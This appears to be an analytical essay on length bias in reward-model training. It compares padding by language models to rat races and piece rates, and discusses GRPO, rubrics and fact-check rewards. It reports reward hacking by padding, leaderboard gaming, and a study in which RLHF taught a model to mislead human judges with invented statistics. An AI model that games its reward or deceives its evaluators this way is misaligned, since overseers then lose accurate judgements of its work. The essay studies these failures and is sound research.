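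Whether the longer answers are better depends on the benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto but fell from 40.1 to 33.9 on AlpacaEval, where its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. Most of the extra length was probably unnecessary. When Li and colleagues scaled down the rewards of longer answers, the larger policy scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost exactly their original length.

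This result is surprising because the Skywork model is one of the newer reward models that gave lower scores to lengthened solutions to school mathematics problems. But Fein and colleagues also found that its scores rose with length on a broader benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.27. A reward model can apparently penalise padding in mathematics and still favour length elsewhere. The correlation is much weaker than those of 2023, but it may be enough to lengthen answers considerably if training goes on long enough.

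### How much lengthening to expect

A result from Shapira and colleagues makes this more precise. For any measurable property g of an answer, such as its length, the best policy under a KL penalty changes the average of g by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

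where the covariance is taken over the reference model's answers to a single prompt. When β is large, so that the policy moves only a little, this is roughly Cov(g, r)/β. Length therefore increases if the reference model's longer answers tend to score higher, and it makes no difference whether they deserve to.

A simple example can separate the deserved part from the rest. Let q be an answer's quality and ℓ its length, both measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average. Suppose they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3, so that better answers tend to be somewhat longer. Suppose too that the reward model adds half a point for each standard deviation of length:

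$$r = q + 0.5\,\ell, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.3\\0.3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here c holds the reward's weights on quality and length, and Σ is their covariance matrix. The best policy multiplies the reference density by e^(r/β). Writing z for the pair (q, ℓ) and completing the square gives

$$e^{-\frac12 z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z \,+\, c^{\top}z/\beta} \;\propto\; e^{-\frac12 (z-\Sigma c/\beta)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\Sigma c/\beta)}$$

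This is a normal distribution with the same covariance as before and a mean of Σc/β, a result that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, also use. The KL divergence from the reference model is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{c^{\top}\Sigma c}{2\beta^2}$$

In this case Σc is (1.15, 0.80) and cᵀΣc is 1.55. The policy reaches a divergence of 0.5 when β is about 1.245. At that β, average quality rises by 1.15/1.245 = 0.92 and average length by 0.80/1.245 = 0.64. The table compares these increases with those from two other rewards at the same divergence.

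| Reward | β | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| q + 0.5ℓ (biased towards length) | 1.245 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| q (perfect) | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| q − 0.3ℓ (length held constant) | 0.954 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Even the perfect reward makes answers longer, by 0.30 standard deviations. If the reference model's answers to a prompt average 200 words with a standard deviation of 80, the average rises to 224 words under the perfect reward and 251 under the biased one. The bias more than doubles the growth in length but reduces the gain in quality by only 8%.

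Longer answers after training are therefore not in themselves evidence of length bias. To tell how much of the growth is excessive, a developer has to know how length correlates with quality in the reference model's answers, which requires a measure of quality other than the reward model. If the reference model's better answers were shorter, a perfect reward would shorten the policy's answers, and unchanged length could then be a sign of bias. In this example, though, a developer who allows no lengthening at all loses only about 5% of the gain in quality.

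The two rewards have to be compared at equal divergence because a reward with a wider spread pushes the policy further from the reference model. With β at 1 for both, the biased reward would look better, raising quality by 1.15 compared with 1.00 for the perfect one, but its policy would have a divergence of 0.775 compared with 0.5 for the perfect reward's policy. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, as Lamparth and colleagues point out.

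Both gains grow with the square root of the divergence. At a divergence of 8 they are four times as large, and the average answer in the example reaches 296 words with the perfect reward and 406 with the biased one. The model is probably inaccurate at that divergence, because it gives an extra word the same value in a long answer as in a short one, while the curve fitted by Zhao and colleagues suggests the word should be worth less in a long answer.

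The same model gives a benchmark for the 2023 experiments by Singhal and colleagues. In it, the share of the reward gain not due to length, by their measure, is one minus the square of the correlation between reward and length. This share is 91% for the perfect reward, so their method would attribute 9% of the gain to length even if the reward model had no bias. For the correlations they found, the model predicts shares of about 48% on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 55% on RLCD. They measured 2%, 53% and 27%.

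The calculation is rough, since real scores are not normally distributed and the experiments pooled answers to different prompts. But all three policies relied on length more than the best policy would have. A likely reason is that the formula for the best policy treats every change to the answers as equally easy to learn, whereas PPO moves in small steps and makes the easy changes first. A 7-billion-parameter model can learn to write another paragraph much more easily than to answer a hard question correctly.

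## Does length bias meet the conditions of a rat race?

A language model that learns to add paragraphs instead of finding right answers resembles an employee who stays late instead of doing better work. In a rat race, though, long hours are informative because less committed workers find them harder. The argument that they lead to waste has six premises:

1. The evaluator cannot easily observe quality.
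2. The input, such as hours or length, said something about quality before anyone began to chase it.
3. Sending more of the input costs worse senders more.
4. Senders compete for a prize that depends on how they compare with one another.
5. The evaluator draws correct conclusions from the input, on average, once senders have adjusted.
6. The senders bear the cost of the excess.

If any of these conditions doesn't hold for reward models, extra length may still be wasteful, but it has a different cause, and a remedy designed for rat races may not work.

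### What evaluators can see

Quality is hard to observe in many tasks for which developers use reward models. Even Stiennon and colleagues often disagreed with one another about which summary was better. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, describe a problem that more careful rating would not solve. In their model, an AI agent's payoff depends on the conversation and the facts, but not on what happens to the user afterwards, whereas a human consultant may want a project to succeed because success will look good on a résumé. A shopper may therefore give high marks to AI advice that sounds convincing and learn months later that it was poor. Quality is easy to observe when a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code.

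Whether length was informative to begin with depends on which answers are compared. Among answers by different writers, the longer one often covers more. But reinforcement learning compares answers that one model gives to the same prompt, and the evidence that length is informative there is weaker. Singhal and colleagues found that, on WebGPT, choosing the longest of several answers from one policy was no better than taking an ordinary one. Raters may have learned to associate length with substance from human writing, where adding length takes work, and then applied that lesson to model output, even though a longer answer there takes no extra work.

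### What an extra paragraph costs

The third premise is single crossing, and nothing about how a model generates text makes it hold. Each token takes about as much computation in a wrong answer as in a right one. The model does not get tired, and the developer pays for the computer.

The training objective does contain one charge, the KL penalty. Let a be an answer, a⁺ the same answer with padding, and b the extra reward that padding earns. According to the formula for the best policy,

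$$\frac{\pi^*(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(a \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\; e^{b/\beta}$$

The policy will favour the padded version if b is larger than

$$\beta \,\ln \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid x)}$$

This threshold is the closest thing to a penalty for padding. It depends on how unusual the padded version is for the reference model, not directly on the quality of the answer. Single crossing would hold only if the reference model padded wrong answers less often than right ones.

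Suppose instead that it pads 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. With β at 0.1, the threshold is 0.1 × ln(0.9/0.1), or about 0.22, for a right answer and 0.1 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.08, for a wrong one. If padding adds 0.3 to the reward, the best policy pads 69% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Padding is then common in both groups, but it still incurs a smaller KL penalty for wrong answers. In projects that switch the KL penalty off, padding incurs no such penalty for either group.

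Whether length can work as a costly signal therefore depends partly on whether models write longer answers when they are right or when they are wrong.

### Length, uncertainty and error

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 language models questions whose correct answers were at most three tokens long, and told the models to be as concise as possible. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. On average, 14% of the tersest model's responses were verbose, compared with 74% of the wordiest model's.

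Verbose responses were also worse as measured by recall, the share of the correct answer's words that a response contained. Their recall was about 12 points lower on average across models and five sets of questions, even though extra words can only add matches. There were exceptions, such as a Gemini model that did better when verbose on questions about books and films.

Some of the extra words look like hedging. Asked for the size of a dataset, which was 3,029, a model answered, "It is very large." Asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, a model listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, when the correct answer was bunny costumes. Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour "verbosity compensation" and found that four models they examined were less certain of their longer responses. They suggest that when no informative first word stands out, a model tends to start with a safe one, such as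 a word from the question, and a sentence that begins this way usually cannot end after three tokens.

Reasoning models do something similar in the reasoning they write before an answer. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, had four open models answer each question 20 times. On competition mathematics, a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model's shortest chain of reasoning for each question reached the right answer 63% of the time, and its longest did so 29% of the time. For the largest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 83% and 59%.

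The comparison was between chains for the same question, which matters because harder questions need more reasoning. In one model, correct chains averaged 4,900 tokens on the easiest third of the mathematics questions and 14,400 on the hardest third. Incorrect chains were longer in both groups, averaging 13,700 and 15,800 tokens. A long chain can therefore mean that the question is hard or that the model is failing to solve it, and someone who sees only the length cannot tell which.

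Results from 2026 are consistent with this. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median incorrect trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, although the two distributions overlapped considerably. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) attributes most of the extra length to steps written after a mistake. The first error usually comes early, and the model then writes many more steps that are individually plausible and consistent with the error, and rarely recovers. *Re²* (2026) had models continue from incorrect answers that were cut off partway. Their accuracy fell more when they started from more of the wrong reasoning.

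The tendency for correct answers to be shorter depends on the task. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight models by measuring the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer is shorter than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means that length doesn't help distinguish them. The values ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, but from 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. These figures pool different questions, so part of the separation comes from differences in difficulty. On one standard set of mathematics problems, the tendency was as strong in models without reasoning training as in reasoning models.

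Longer reasoning sometimes goes with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports modest gains with length for most models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of questions where its traces were shortest and 0.58 on the quarter where they were longest. On the hardest science questions in the study by Hassid and colleagues, correct chains were as long as incorrect ones or slightly longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that accuracy in two other families of models rises with the length of the reasoning, peaks and then falls.

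Longer factual reports also contain more errors, but this doesn't show that their individual claims are less reliable. In *HalluCXR* (2026), AI descriptions of chest X-rays that contained a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, while those without one averaged 402. A longer description makes more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. If every claim has a 5% chance of being false, a description with five claims has a 23% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has a 64% chance.

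The relevant evidence on the cost of padding comes from comparisons within a single question, which mostly suggest that wrong answers come with more text. This pattern may apply less to the reference model, which developers usually train by imitation before reinforcement learning begins. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that the link between length and error is weaker in models trained that way. Most of these studies also measured mathematical reasoning, while reward models mainly score finished replies to open requests. For mathematics and short factual answers, single crossing seems to fail and may even be reversed. Nobody has shown that it holds for requests such as advice on a difficult letter.

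### Is substance harder to fake?

A defender of length as a signal can answer that raters reward worked steps, specific examples and additional points, such as a ninth cause of a war, rather than word count itself. A model that knows the subject can readily produce a correct ninth cause, while one that does not has to guess. Correct detail would then be harder for the worse model to produce, even if padding would not be.

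This holds only if the detail is correct. A model without the relevant knowledge can write a false ninth cause in as many words as a true one. The signal therefore works only if the evaluator can tell true detail from false, and an evaluator who can do that for every detail already observes quality and has little need of a signal. But a historian without time to check all nine causes might check one at random, and that check could expose a model that invents causes. A rater who checks none gives invented detail the same credit as real detail.

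Job applications allow a test of the same idea with people. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied short proposals that freelancers wrote to apply for coding jobs. They gave each proposal one score for how specifically it addressed the job and another for generic points, such as clear English and relevant experience. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher on specificity improved an applicant's chances as much as bidding $27 less. The same increase in the generic score was equivalent to bidding about $7 less.

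Employers thus valued writing that is harder to fake. But language models are very good at producing text that looks specific, and by 2024 specificity was worth only $16 to an applicant.

### A written signal that lost its cost

Galdin and Silbert used data from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a proposal and a price. The data covered about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. A language model graded each proposal on nine criteria, and those that measured specificity counted double. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for specificity. Combined scores ran from 0 to 18. The site also recorded how long most applicants took to apply after opening the job post, which Galdin and Silbert used as a measure of effort.

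Before ChatGPT, the average applicant spent about a minute and a half on a proposal. Applicants who spent longer wrote higher-scoring proposals, and the same worker also scored higher when they spent longer. Among applicants who got the job, both effort and the score predicted whether they would finish it with a five-star rating. Once the researchers accounted for effort, the score predicted much less, so employers seem to have valued good proposals largely as evidence of effort.

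In April 2023 the site added a tool that wrote proposals at the click of a button. Its proposals averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer tended to score lower. Across all the later data, scores no longer predicted five-star ratings.

Hiring changed for other reasons in those years too, so a comparison of before and after cannot isolate the loss of the signal. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT. A worker with ability a and a cost c of doing the job chooses a price b and an effort e to maximise

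$$P(b,e)\,(b-c) - C(e;a)$$

where P is the chance of being hired and C is the cost of writing the proposal, which the worker pays whether hired or not. The model assumes single crossing: an extra minute of effort costs an abler worker less.

The researchers estimated P from actual hiring and worked backwards from each worker's choices. Suppose a worker asks for $140 and has a 4% chance of getting the job, and each extra dollar would lower that chance by 0.05 percentage points. Then $140 is the worker's best price only if it exceeds c, the cost of doing the job, by $80, so c must be $60. If another minute on the proposal would raise the chance by one percentage point, that minute is worth 1% of the $80, or 80 cents. Since the worker stopped there, the effort of that minute must also cost about 80 cents. Someone who goes further for the same gain must find the effort easier, so the researchers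 infer that this person has higher ability.

Ability in this sense is therefore inferred from effort. It still seems to reflect something employers care about, because workers with higher estimated ability were more likely to earn five stars. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with estimated ability, while the workers' country, reputation and speed of reply explained only about 3% of its variation.

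Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market without informative proposals. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers could no longer recognise able workers, and those workers could not easily compete on price because they tended to need higher pay. Average wages fell by 5%. These figures come from a simulation that removes only the signal, so they don't measure what happened to hiring after 2022.

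Making writing easier doesn't always make it a worse signal of expertise. In experiments on hiring and startup investing, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) found that giving applicants ChatGPT reduced evaluators' accuracy by 4 to 9%, but improved it for applicants from countries where English is not the main language. Presumably the tool removed differences in fluency that had hidden differences in expertise. The effect on accuracy depends on how much easier the tool makes writing for experts than for everyone else.

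The freelancers' proposals appear to have met the single-crossing condition until machine writing removed it. Language models' answers never met it, because long answers have always been easy for the models to produce.

### Who is competing with whom?

Group relative policy optimisation, which scores each answer against others to the same prompt, looks like a contest for rank. Suppose a policy writes four equally good answers of 100, 120, 140 and 160 words, and the reward model adds 0.01 points per word. The rewards differ from the group's average by −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 standard deviations, and training makes the two longer answers more probable. If every answer later grows by 100 words, these four numbers and the pressure to lengthen stay the same. The numbers would also be the same if the reward model added only 0.001 points per word, because the method divides by the spread of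 the rewards. A small length bias can therefore make training strongly favour longer answers when the answers differ in little else.

But one policy wrote all four answers, so there are no competitors with separate interests. In a rat race, everyone would gain from an agreement to go home earlier. In this example, shortening all four answers would lower the policy's average reward, because the reward model gives more reward for each extra word regardless of the other answers. The lengthening also doesn't depend on comparing answers within a group, since Singhal and colleagues found it with PPO, which makes no such comparison.

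Laboratories that compete on a public leaderboard do have separate interests. On Chatbot Arena, users ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine the models' ranking. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular there.

The best-known dispute concerned Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation in the arena, and it came close to the top. Meta released a different model to the public, and critics complained about this and about the experimental version's long, chatty answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) later identified 27 private variants Meta had tested in the arena before the launch. The arena allowed some companies to test many versions and disclose only the best result.

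Such testing helps a company even if no variant is better than another. If 27 equally good variants each have a score with a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. Testing also lets the company find out what voters like, which may include longer answers. Neither the dispute nor the number of variants shows how much of Llama 4's ranking came from the length of its answers.

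Laboratories still have an incentive to lengthen their answers. On compar:IA, the French voting site, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of almost 10 percentage points in its chance of winning. Suppose length caused all of that rise. If one of two equally good laboratories doubled the length of its answers, it would win about 60% of the votes. If the other did the same, each would again win half the votes, but users would have twice as much to read, and neither laboratory could shorten its answers alone without losing votes.

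The competition between laboratories for arena rankings comes closest to a rat race, but the length of an answer still doesn't show voters which laboratory is better, because a weak laboratory can double the length of its answers as easily as a strong one. Laboratories therefore compete by putting effort into whatever decides the ranking. Arena operators can weaken this incentive by adjusting their rankings for style.

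### Frozen and retrained evaluators

Employers in a rat race interpret long hours correctly, and those in Holmström's model subtract the effort they expect. A reward model that stays fixed during training can do neither, so in the terms used for the other mechanisms, the evaluator is fooled. It learned how much to reward length from earlier answers, and it keeps adding the same amount per unit of length however long the answers become. If it adds half a point for each standard deviation of length and the average answer grows by two standard deviations, the average reward rises by a full point with no gain in quality.

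Developers can collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Whether this removes the length bonus depends on why raters preferred longer answers. The raters in the earlier example like useful information and mildly dislike padding. When the extra words were useful in 60% of pairs, they chose the longer answer 64% of the time. A reward model whose only input is which answer is longer will score that answer higher by ln(0.64/0.36), or about 0.58. Suppose training then fills the answers with padding, so that the extra words are useful in only 20% of the new pairs. Because the raters already disliked padding, they now choose the longer answer only 48% of the time, and the retrained model scores it about 0.08 lower than the shorter one.

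If raters instead favour the longer of two equally good answers whatever the extra words contain, the reward model will learn the same bonus for length each time it is retrained. Fresh data corrects a reward model that has gone out of date, but not a mistake that raters keep making.

Comparisons also cannot reveal a flaw that every answer shares. If every new answer ends with the same useless summary, the summary cannot explain why a rater preferred one answer to another, so the retrained model learns nothing about whether to drop it. For the model to learn this, developers would have to include some answers without the summary.

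Employers on Freelancer.com show how human evaluators may adapt. Before ChatGPT, freelancers whose proposals scored three points higher were 30 to 40% more likely to be hired. This advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell to about 10% after the site introduced its writing tool. Nobody had to retrain the employers, who experienced the consequences of bad hires themselves. A rater who compares two answers and moves on usually gets no such feedback.

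### Who bears the waste?

Associates in a rat race give up their own evenings, which is why so many of them say they would trade money for time, but a policy has no free time to lose. In the formal model by Immorlica and colleagues, the user bears the cost of the conversation, and the AI agent's payoff does not include it. In practice the developer also pays to generate the text. When the answers of the larger policy trained by Li and colleagues doubled in length, the cost of generating them would have roughly doubled too. A company that charges customers by the token may recover that money, in which case the customer pays higher fees and also spends more time reading.

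This removes one source of pressure for reform. Workers in a rat race have a reason to support a limit on hours, but complaints about wordy answers have to come from users or from the people who pay for the computers. Laboratories competing on a leaderboard are a partial exception, since they pay for the extra tokens and might welcome a rule that also bound their rivals.

### Which mechanism fits

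Within a single training run against a fixed reward model, the evidence best fits multitask distortion. The reward model gives too much credit for length, as a page rate overpays a technical writer for routine manuals, and the policy responds by writing longer answers. A case for signalling would have to show that the reference model is less likely to pad wrong answers than right ones, and that the reward model favours length no more than this difference justifies. Developers could test the first condition by appending the same closing paragraph to right and wrong answers and comparing its probability under the reference model.

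Over repeated rounds with fresh comparisons, multitask distortion remains the better description as long as raters overvalue length. Signal jamming would fit better if raters learned to discount the usual padding but still marked down any answer without it, as the teacher in the earlier example marks down the one student who does not pad an essay. An experiment could test this by giving raters short and padded versions of the same answers after several rounds of training. If signal jamming is the better description, the short versions would lose even though the raters judged typical padded answers accurately.

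Competition between laboratories most closely resembles a contest. It would become more like a rat race if voters began to check details and long answers from weaker models lost votes for their errors. Length would then hurt weak laboratories more than strong ones, and voters could learn something from an answer's length.

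## Paying for output: checks, rubrics and better judges

The workers on Akerlof's assembly line raced because the firm could count only what they produced together. A firm that can count each worker's output can pay for it directly, through a piece rate, and has less reason to look at hours. The counterpart in AI training is the verifiable reward, which a program gives for a correct result regardless of the answer's length. Both methods depend on how much of the work's quality the check can measure.

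### Piece rates and quality

The best-known evidence comes from Safelite, the largest installer of car windows in the United States. During 1994 and 1995, new managers moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate of about $20 a window, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied the company's monthly records for 3,707 installers. Safelite introduced the piece rate gradually, so most installers appear in the records under both systems.

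Output per worker rose by 36%, after adjusting for the month and year. When Lazear compared installers only with their own earlier output, the gain was 20%. A little over half of the improvement therefore came from the same people fitting more windows. Much of the rest came from a change in who worked there, because the most productive installers became less likely to leave than the others. Long hours in a rat race also sort workers, but they waste time, whereas the piece rate attracted fast installers by letting them earn more.

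Safelite also had a way to discourage careless work. A badly fitted windshield usually broke soon, and the company knew who had installed it. That installer had to replace it without pay and buy the new glass.

When people work faster, quality can fall if nobody traces defects to the workers responsible. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment at five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. In some periods, workers could earn a bonus of about 40% of their base pay for producing more. Managers checked quality only lightly and did not record who had made each item, but the researchers hired inspectors who secretly recorded this. The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%.

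A firm might still want to pay such a bonus. If a worker made 98 good items and 2 defective ones before the bonus, the same worker would make about 112 good ones and 4 defective ones with it. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the firm gains unless a defective item costs it more than seven good ones are worth. A defect might cost that much for a firm that makes brakes but not for one that makes clocks.

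Helper, Kleiner and Wang (2010) explain in *Analyzing Compensation Methods in Manufacturing* why paying only for good pieces often fails. If pay depends on strict quality standards, managers and workers argue over who caused a fault instead of looking for its source. Workers also lose money whenever they stop to suggest an improvement. In the late nineteenth century, most American factory workers earned piece rates, but by 2003 fewer than 5% of workers did.

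Helper and colleagues studied plants at two firms that replaced piece rates with hourly pay or a shared bonus. Workers then did worse on tasks that were easy to observe and better on those that were hard to observe, and profits rose. Both firms had also changed how they made their products, so the new pay systems may not fully explain these results.

### Rewards for a correct answer

Training with a verifiable reward requires questions with known answers, or programming tasks with tests. The policy writes several answers to each question, usually with its reasoning first. A program compares the final result in each answer with the known one, or runs the code against the tests. Answers that pass get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then makes the passing answers more likely.

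Both answers to the traveller's question about the train would score 1, so the ninety-word answer would lose its half-point lead. With a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's mix of short and long correct answers. But the reward doesn't encourage concision either, because short correct answers score no higher than long ones.

Answers have nevertheless grown longer under verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, and the model's answers lengthened throughout training. Many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason, for instance by rechecking its steps. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth came from a flaw in GRPO, the training method.

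### A discount for long wrong answers

If we leave out the clipping rule, each GRPO update increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\,\log \pi(o_i \mid x)$$

where G is the number of answers in the group, |oᵢ| is the length of answer oᵢ in tokens, and Aᵢ is how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. A wrong answer has a negative A, so the update makes it less probable. But the division by length means that a wrong answer of 400 tokens gets only a quarter of the penalty for a wrong answer of 100 tokens. Among correct answers, the short ones get the larger boost.

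Liu and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also stops dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, a step that had given extra weight to questions the policy almost always got right or almost always got wrong.

To see how much the division can matter, suppose the policy writes only four answers to a question, each 25% of the time. The table shows each answer's weight under GRPO, Aᵢ/|oᵢ|, and under Dr. GRPO with a constant of 100. The last two columns give each answer's share after an update that changes it by ten times the difference between its weight and the average weight.

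| Answer | Tokens | GRPO weight | Dr. GRPO weight | Share after GRPO | Share after Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | +0.0050 | +0.0050 | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| Right | 200 | +0.0050 | +0.0050 | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| Wrong | 100 | −0.0100 | −0.0050 | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| Wrong | 400 | −0.0025 | −0.0050 | 23.1% | 20.0% |

The average answer has 225 tokens before the update. With identical rewards, it grows to about 231 under GRPO and shrinks to 220 under Dr. GRPO. The growth under GRPO comes from the wrong answers, whose average length rises from 250 tokens to 279.

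Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics, separately with GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks, and it solved problems about as well as the one trained with GRPO.

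Other experiments also link the extra length to wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a method similar to GRPO produced longer outputs when it trained on right and wrong answers than when it trained only on right ones. *R²PO* (2026) compares early and late stages of GRPO training on 100 grade-school mathematics questions. Right answers stayed at 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. The increase is small, and such easy questions probably produced few wrong answers to measure.

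The correction does not seem to change what models learn. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that its comparisons of training on right and wrong answers came out the same way with the corrected method.

Liu and colleagues also found GRPO's division by length in all five open-source PPO programs they examined. Some of the lengthening in PPO experiments with learned reward models could therefore be an artefact of the code. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because Singhal and colleagues also saw answers get longer under DPO.

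The growth in length that remains after the correction is more likely to be useful reasoning. In the simple calculation above, Dr. GRPO lengthens answers only if right answers to a question are longer on average than wrong ones. This may be true early in training, when many short answers skip the working, but in finished reasoning models, right answers to a question tend to come from shorter chains of reasoning than wrong ones.

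Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" are weak evidence that a model is reasoning usefully. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already used them before the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. R1-Zero used them more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

### Rubrics and fact checks

Most requests have no single correct answer that a program can check. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and have a language model mark each answer against it. For the student's question about the causes of the First World War, the criteria might include mentioning the alliance system and the assassination in Sarajevo. The reward is the share of criteria the answer meets.

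Car mechanics provide a rough parallel. *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* (Jackson and Schneider, 2013) studied a chain of repair shops whose owner asked mechanics at three shops to inspect cars with a checklist and hand in the completed forms. The mechanics used the checklist on about a third of cars, and the revenue they generated rose by 20%. They worked longer and made more repairs. When the monitoring ended, they stopped using the checklist and revenue fell back.

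The checklist evidently made the mechanics inspect the cars more carefully. But a more careful inspection also gives a garage more repairs to sell, and revenue does not measure how many of those repairs the cars needed.

A rubric gives a policy a similar incentive to include more. Mentioning a point with even a 10% chance of being on the rubric raises the expected score, so the best policy mentions everything that might be on it. But if a listed point adds 1 to the score and an irrelevant one subtracts c, a point is worth including only if its chance of being listed is above c/(1 + c). If c is 0.25, the threshold is 20%.

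Rewards for factual accuracy involve a similar choice between coverage and precision. A grader splits the answer into claims and looks up each one. Suppose a model could make seven claims about a historical figure, and their chances of being true are 95%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 45%, 30% and 10%. The table shows how many of these claims the model should include to earn the most under different rewards.

| Reward | Claims made | Expected true claims | Expected false claims |
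|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each true claim | 7 | 4.20 | 2.80 |
| 1 for each true claim, minus 1 for each false one | 4 | 3.35 | 0.65 |
| 1 for each true claim, minus 3 for each false one | 3 | 2.65 | 0.35 |
| Share of claims that are true | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A model rewarded only for coverage writes a long answer full of guesses, while one rewarded only for precision writes a single safe sentence. Deducting points for false claims makes the length of the answer depend on what the model knows. A less knowledgeable model loses more points on average for each extra claim, so the single-crossing condition holds and a long answer becomes evidence of knowledge.

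Deducting points for invented claims deters them only if the grader checks often enough for the size of the deduction. If the grader checks one claim in nine at random and credits the rest, an invented claim earns a point eight times out of nine. The deduction for a caught claim then has to be more than 8 points for inventing claims to lose points on average.

Too large a deduction for wrong answers can stop a model from answering at all. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested this on grade-school mathematics. Their model scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost a set amount for a wrong answer. It was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering scored higher on average than "I don't know" if the deduction was below 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

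With a deduction of about 9, the model learned to leave almost every problem unanswered, including ones it could have solved. With a deduction of about 3, it kept answering even though that is slightly above the calculated threshold, probably because training made its answers more accurate before it could learn to stop trying.

A fact check also rewards true claims that nobody needs. For example, the long train answer would get a point for explaining that a journey lasts from departure to arrival. A rubric can exclude such claims, but someone has to decide in advance what belongs in a good answer.

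### Better judges

Developers can also try to improve the judging by hiring experts, giving them more time or providing AI assistance. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that capable judges could still do badly even when they had a reason to be careful. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it.

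The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and paid them more for correct judgements. Each judge had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. After the researchers trained the model with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, the judges' approval rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the model's accuracy barely changed. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the judges accepted 47% of its answers before training and 70% afterwards.

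The trained model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. Invented statistics are a form of visible effort, as length is, and a reward that ignored length would not necessarily discourage them.

More careful judgements in the training data did not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues also built a reward model from the judgements of people who had no time limit. After they trained a model with it, the three-minute judges accepted 65% of its wrong answers, up from 41% before. The reward model may have learned only a rough version of what the careful judges did.

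Adding more judges would not necessarily help either, because voting makes judges more accurate only if they are right more than half the time. After that training, judges were wrong 58.5% of the time. If each judge had this chance of error on every question, independently of the others, a majority of five would be wrong 66% of the time. With an error rate of 31%, the rate for the original programming model, the majority would be wrong only 18% of the time.

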